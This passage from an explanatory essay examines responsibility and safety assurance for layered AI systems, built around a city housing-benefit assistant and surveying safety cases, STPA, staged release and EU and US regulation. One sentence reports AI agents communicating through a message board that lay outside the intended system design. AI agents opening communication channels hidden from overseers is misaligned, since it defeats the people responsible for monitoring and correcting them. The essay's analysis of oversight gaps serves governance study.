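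The remedies are less separate than the table suggests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that closing one gap often requires work on others. If nobody risks blame, for instance, people have less incentive to prevent harm. They also warn against expecting a new technique or law to solve the whole problem. For example, a tool that explained the model's answer perfectly would not oblige the city to listen to the claimant. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and to fit what people can do.

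Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the gaps are older than AI, since large bureaucracies have long made decisions that no one person controlled. But software has moved discretion from officials who meet the public to the specialists who turn rules into programs. Whoever set the search ranking helped decide this woman's claim, though she will never meet them and voters cannot remove them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described how private contractors in some American states could not or would not explain errors in the systems used to allocate welfare.

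Some responses to harm can begin before anyone decides who is to blame. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four: stopping the harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The city can restore the woman's benefit and pay what it owes her as soon as it discovers the error, even if it is still arguing with the integrator. The integrator can change the ranking. But the city can act only if someone notices the error, and the woman may not appeal if the letter describes the proposed rule as the law.

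### When does not knowing excuse someone?

Most of the parties could say they did not know. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and causes it to go blind. The doctor did not know of the danger, but would have learned of it by reading the latest issue of a medical journal. Smith calls the earlier failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it left the doctor ignorant of the danger.

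Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor deserves blame for the blindness or only for the failure to read. The difference matters when luck determines whether harm follows. Suppose two housing offices skip the same test, but only one then wrongly refuses a claim. If people deserve blame only for the earlier failure, both offices are equally to blame. On either view, a person who pleads ignorance has to account for why they didn't know.

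For AI systems, it helps to separate ignorance that was unavoidable, ignorance that would have been costly to remove, and ignorance that somebody arranged.

The best excuse is unavoidable ignorance. No one can list every question that will lead a large model to a wrong answer, so a provider that tested carefully is not to blame for failing to foresee a particular one. But the provider usually knows that such questions exist. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger. Ignorance is therefore a better excuse for the particular error than for the decision to use the system where such an error would be disastrous.

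When ignorance would be expensive to remove, whether it is a good excuse depends on how the expense compares with the harm. Suppose an extra test would cost the city £5,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would wrongly deprive 200 households of £1,000 each. On average the test would prevent £20,000 of losses, so its cost is a poor excuse for skipping it. If the test cost £500,000, the excuse would be much better. Money is only part of the comparison, since a family that loses its home may never fully recover. The city also has a motive to overestimate the cost of the test and underestimate the risk of skipping it, because the city would pay for the test while the claimants bear the risk.

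People sometimes choose not to know something because they fear the answer. A provider might not run a test because the results could help someone sue. A city might sign a contract that forbids it from examining the search ranking. According to Zerilli and colleagues, many public bodies buy AI systems at arm's length from software firms, and usually treat the purchase as routine, without needing a minister's approval. An official who had good reason to ask questions about such a purchase but chose not to cannot later use ignorance as an excuse.

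An organisation can also keep others ignorant. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several died. After the first overdose at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the manufacturer told the hospital that it knew of no others, although it had received reports from elsewhere. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected a setting quickly. The staff had a good excuse for not suspecting the machine sooner, but the manufacturer could not defend itself by citing their ignorance, because it had helped cause it.

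The same fact can fall under different headings for different parties. Suppose the integrator knows that the search favours recent documents and keeps this confidential. The caseworker could not have known. The city could have found out, perhaps at some expense, by testing the search or insisting on a different contract. The integrator cannot claim ignorance as an excuse.

### Secrecy and the plea that nobody could have known

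A company whose system causes harm may say that the system was too complex for anyone to foresee the problem. That is a claim about what a proper investigation would have found, so if the company kept investigators out, it cannot offer their failure to find the problem as evidence.

Suppose five outside teams each have a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In practice the teams' results would probably be correlated, so the true figure would be lower. But a company that turned all five away would still have reduced its own chance of learning about the flaw, and would have little basis for calling it undiscoverable.

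If a company restricted access to its system and says that nobody could have found a flaw, it should have to show this, for example by opening its test records to an independent expert. The company may be telling the truth, since some faults escape every inspector and secrecy does not prove that this one was discoverable. But it controlled the access, whereas complexity alone would have left an outsider with roughly the same difficulty as the company's own engineers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that developers also make products inaccessible to users and the public when their own staff can understand the mechanism.

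There are serious objections to full transparency. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several, including the loss of privacy when data becomes public. If the housing office released every conversation with its assistant, anyone could read about the debts, illnesses and family disputes of claimants, who had no part in building the system.

A provider could keep claimants' records from the public and still let an auditor examine how the assistant handled them. If a competent and independent auditor then missed the flaw, the provider could reasonably say that the flaw had been hard to find. That excuse is much weaker if the provider refused everyone access and gave the claimants' privacy as the reason.

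### The cost of waiting

Keeping a system out of use can also harm people. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the comparison is sound, keeping the cars off the road would have led to more injuries. The people harmed by a delay are harder to identify than those harmed by a release, because nobody can say which crashes a driverless car would have avoided. The lack of a guarantee also isn't enough by itself to make release wrong, since doctors, caseworkers and medicines don't come with one either.

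The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a careful version of this argument. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable. But they reply that this argument comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because nobody has yet established what counts as reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

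The requirement about each person matters because a system that does better on average can still harm people who would have been fine without it. Suppose doctors miss 10,000 of the 100,000 cancers they examine in a year, and an AI would miss 8,000. Delaying the AI by a year would mean 2,000 more missed cancers. But the AI might catch 5,000 that the doctors miss, and miss 3,000 that they would have caught. If nobody could tell beforehand which patients would have those 3,000 cancers, every patient would have reason to prefer the AI. If most of those patients had dark skin, because the AI had learned from photographs of pale skin, releasing it for everyone would be unfair to them. Hospitals could use it only for patients on whom it worked well while the developers improved it.

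The housing office faces a milder version of this choice. If the assistant would cut the wait for a decision from eight weeks to three, some claimants could lose their homes if the office delays its release. But the office can reverse a wrongful refusal, and it can start with simple claims while caseworkers check every answer. It can also check whether the assistant makes fewer mistakes than its staff, though it would first have to count the staff's mistakes, which it may never have done.

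The argument from averages is weakest for systems that could cause a rare and enormous harm. Suppose an AI agent produces benefits worth £1 million a day, but also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is £10 million a day, ten times the benefit. Yet the agent would have about a 99% chance of running for 1,000 days without causing that damage, and its record would then show only benefits.

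## What can be offered in place of a guarantee?

If the housing office goes ahead without a guarantee, it can still ask for good reasons to think the assistant is safe enough, and limit the damage if those reasons turn out to be wrong. Older industries have several methods for this, but each stops working when someone upstream withholds a fact the method needs.

### A safety case for the assistant

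A safety case sets out a claim, an argument for it and the supporting evidence. Waymo uses one when deciding whether to release new software, and British regulators have long required them from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A very short one for the housing assistant might assert that, when caseworkers use it for simple claims, it leads to a wrongful refusal in at most 1 in 1,000.

The argument is that the assistant can cause a wrongful refusal only if it gives a wrong answer and the caseworker fails to notice. Suppose each claim involves one question. If at most 2% of answers are wrong and caseworkers miss at most 5% of the wrong ones, the share of claims that end in a wrongful refusal is at most

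0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

| What the argument needs | Evidence | Can the city check it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of answers are wrong | The assistant answered 150 test questions without an error | Yes |
| Caseworkers miss at most 5% of wrong answers | Caseworkers noticed all 60 wrong answers that testers had planted | Yes |
| The test questions resemble those in use | Testers drew them at random from last year's simple claims | Yes |
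| The model in use is the one the city tested | The provider says it has not changed the model | No, the city has only the provider's word |

The rule of three gives the 2% and 5% limits, each with 95% confidence. But these limits may not hold for a replacement model, and its mistakes might also be harder to spot than the planted ones.

Writing the case down shows the office where this weakness is but does not remove it. The office could ask for cryptographic proof of which model answered, or lock the versions of the parts it controls. It could also repeat the 150 questions every month, which would take an expert about 12.5 hours at five minutes per answer.

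A safety case can also fail because the people who wrote it overlooked a risk. This one covers wrongful refusals, but not a claimant's records reaching the wrong person.

### Starting from the harm

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for finding such omissions called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, instead of asking which part might break. In the housing office, the work might go like this:

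1. Name a loss and the condition that could lead to it. A household loses its home because the office has refused a valid claim and not corrected the mistake.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back to them. Caseworkers decide claims, for example, and learn of their mistakes mainly through appeals.
3. For each action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Reversing a refusal after the eviction is too late.
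4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise. The office might reverse a refusal too late because the claimant did not appeal, and she might not have appealed because the letter described a proposed rule as the law.

The last step leads to the consultation paper in the search index, although no component is faulty and nobody has examined the model's weights.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an American model helped decide which patients got extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

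STPA produces a list of dangers but no estimate of how likely each one is. It also depends on the diagram being complete. If the provider adds its own instructions to every prompt without telling the integrator, the diagram will omit them, and nobody will ask how they might conflict with the integrator's.

Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is too new for traditional ideas about safety to apply. Their position is convincing for the housing assistant, where people set up nearly all the connections, but less so for agents that can make new ones. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 would not have appeared on a diagram of the intended system, though a good analyst might still have asked how the agents could communicate.

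### Narrowing the conditions of use

The office can also limit the assistant to situations where there is good evidence about how it behaves. Makers of self-driving cars do this when they specify a car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself.

Suppose 80% of claims are simple, and the assistant gets 1% of simple claims and 10% of complex claims wrong. If caseworkers used it for everything, it would err on 2.8% of claims. Restricting it to simple claims would cut its error rate to 1%, provided that someone can tell which claims are simple. If a tenth of the complex claims were mistaken for simple ones, the error rate on the claims it handled would be about 1.2%.

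An ordinary program could do the sorting by checking the number of adults in the household and the types of income. This would be more dependable than asking the language model whether a claim looks simple. The restriction fails when nobody recorded the important condition. If the provider knows that its model handles dates badly and does not tell the office, the office will not think to exclude claims that depend on a date.

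### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new approval for every small improvement would discourage makers from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, but must apply again for most significant changes outside the plan.

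The maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release an update only if it passes a fixed test. The regulator would need to know how many versions the maker had tested. If 20 inadequate versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker specified at the original assessment do not count as one.

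Such plans work best when the maker controls the changes. The housing assistant's integrator could get approval to update the search index weekly and run a set of test questions after each update. But its plan could not cover a change to the provider's model that the integrator never hears about.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone finds it. Suppose a fault causes one wrongful refusal in every 1,000 questions, and the office takes 30 days to respond to the fault. At 500 questions a day, about 15 claimants would be wrongly refused. If the office began with a tenth of the questions, the expected number would be 1.5.

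However, a smaller release provides less evidence. There would be about a 22% chance (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰) that the fault caused no wrongful refusals during those 30 days, and the office might then extend the assistant to everyone. The office might also miss wrongful refusals that did occur, since claimants do not always appeal.

AI companies release some models this way. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then released it publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Such assessments may show whether a model is dangerous in an attacker's hands, but they provide little evidence of how it handles housing benefit.

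Staged release also requires that the system can be withdrawn. A provider can switch off a model that customers reach through an API, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The housing office could lose the ability to withdraw the assistant in practice if it dismissed so many caseworkers that it could no longer process claims without it.

### What EU law requires before release

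If the city were in the European Union, the AI Act would eventually require some of these measures. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The housing assistant could well be one. The Act exempts certain systems that pose no significant risk, but a company that relies on this exemption must document its reasons before release.

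Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must first carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For the housing assistant, the integrator would probably do this, assessing its own work. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems such as face recognition, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission may extend outside assessment to other uses on the list, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*.

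A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the requirements those standards cover. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

The missing standards are one reason the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as public services and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that released its assistant today could therefore run it for more than three years before the rules applied, unless the design changed significantly.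 The parties could easily disagree about whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the deadline. Even someone who wants stricter rules could accept the second point, since a later deadline gives an integrator no method for assessing a model it cannot inspect.

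The Act's rules for foundation models already apply, so for now EU law covers the model but leaves out much of the assistant built on it. Safety evaluations have a similar gap. Neumann and Singh observe that most examine either the foundation model alone or the finished application as a black box, and overlook the components in between.

After release, the company responsible for a high-risk system will have to report serious incidents, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. If the system does not comply with the Act, the company must correct, withdraw or recall it, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* explains.

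### A duty to inform the next company

Article 25 reaches further through the layers than any other part of the Act, and it will apply to systems like the housing assistant from December 2027. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's maker. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act.

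A further duty applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. For example, if the integrator adapts a general chatbot for benefit claims, the chatbot's maker must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Since the 2026 amendments, authorities can fine companies that breach either duty.

This is the information that the safety case lacked, but the article has exceptions. The chatbot's maker does not have to cooperate with the integrator if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a restriction can protect claimants, but it can also serve only to spare the supplier from answering questions. Companies that publish open-source components need no written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The duty to cooperate also does not override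 trade-secret protection.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes further difficulties:

- An integrator that gets its model through a cloud host may have no contract with the company that made the model.
- An agent may call on a web service while it is running, and the service's operator may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system.
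- The Act does not say exactly what information a supplier must provide.

Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duties seem uncertain or excessive. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and large suppliers may prefer lighter duties. But whatever the sponsors prefer, companies are building these systems without those contracts.

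Some firms spread development over several legal entities to obscure which one is responsible, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The tactic has limited success because actual control of the system counts under the Act.

Public authorities can obtain more than customers can. *Article 74* lets them see a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and have exhausted tests and document checks or found them insufficient. *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu then requires them to protect any trade secrets. The 2024 wording of *Article 75* also let an authority that could not get information about a foundation model ask the EU's AI Office, which had to supply whatever it considered relevant within 30 days.

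A claimant has none of these powers.

### Evidence that a company will not disclose

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can help injured people obtain evidence, but only in court, after the harm has happened. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product.

If an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

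The directive can apply to several layers of a system, because the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the product. However, it covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a woman who lost only her housing benefit would have to rely on other law. She might have a claim under the directive if the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

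### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

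Neither law requires developers to let outsiders verify what they publish. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such requirement in any state.

These three laws cover the model and its developer, but not the rest of the stack, such as the integrator's prompt and search ranking. They also concern extreme harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer would not have to report that its model had misstated a benefit rule.

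### Promises that companies can rewrite

Before these laws, the public relied mainly on developers' voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and it keeps its seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Anthropic's top grade of C+ is therefore a matter of opinion. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators.

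The previous edition had already found that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments, as Cumming reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode and that governments have not yet put a durable alternative in place.

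A company has a strong incentive to abandon a promise to pause, because pausing hurts it most when rivals are close behind. A promise that binds all the competing companies might last longer. Rubio-Licht reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body would still test only the models, not the products that other companies build on them.

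### When paperwork replaces safety

Nearly all these measures produce documents, which an organisation can write without making anything safer. The Future of Life Institute says that published safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For example, it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of its executives.

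Kroll and colleagues describe how risk management can become an end in itself, so that staff carry out the procedures without reducing any risk. In their account, Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS was safe because a similar system had worked well in a military tanker. The evidence was real, but the tanker's system differed in key ways. A provider makes the same mistake if it argues that a model can handle benefit claims because it has a good record as a writing assistant.

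Safety cases have failed this way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers in the design.

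This is a reason to change who writes and tests the documents, and what happens when they are wrong. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. The housing office could give its most sceptical caseworker a day a week to search for claims that would disprove the safety case, and let them suspend the assistant if they find one.
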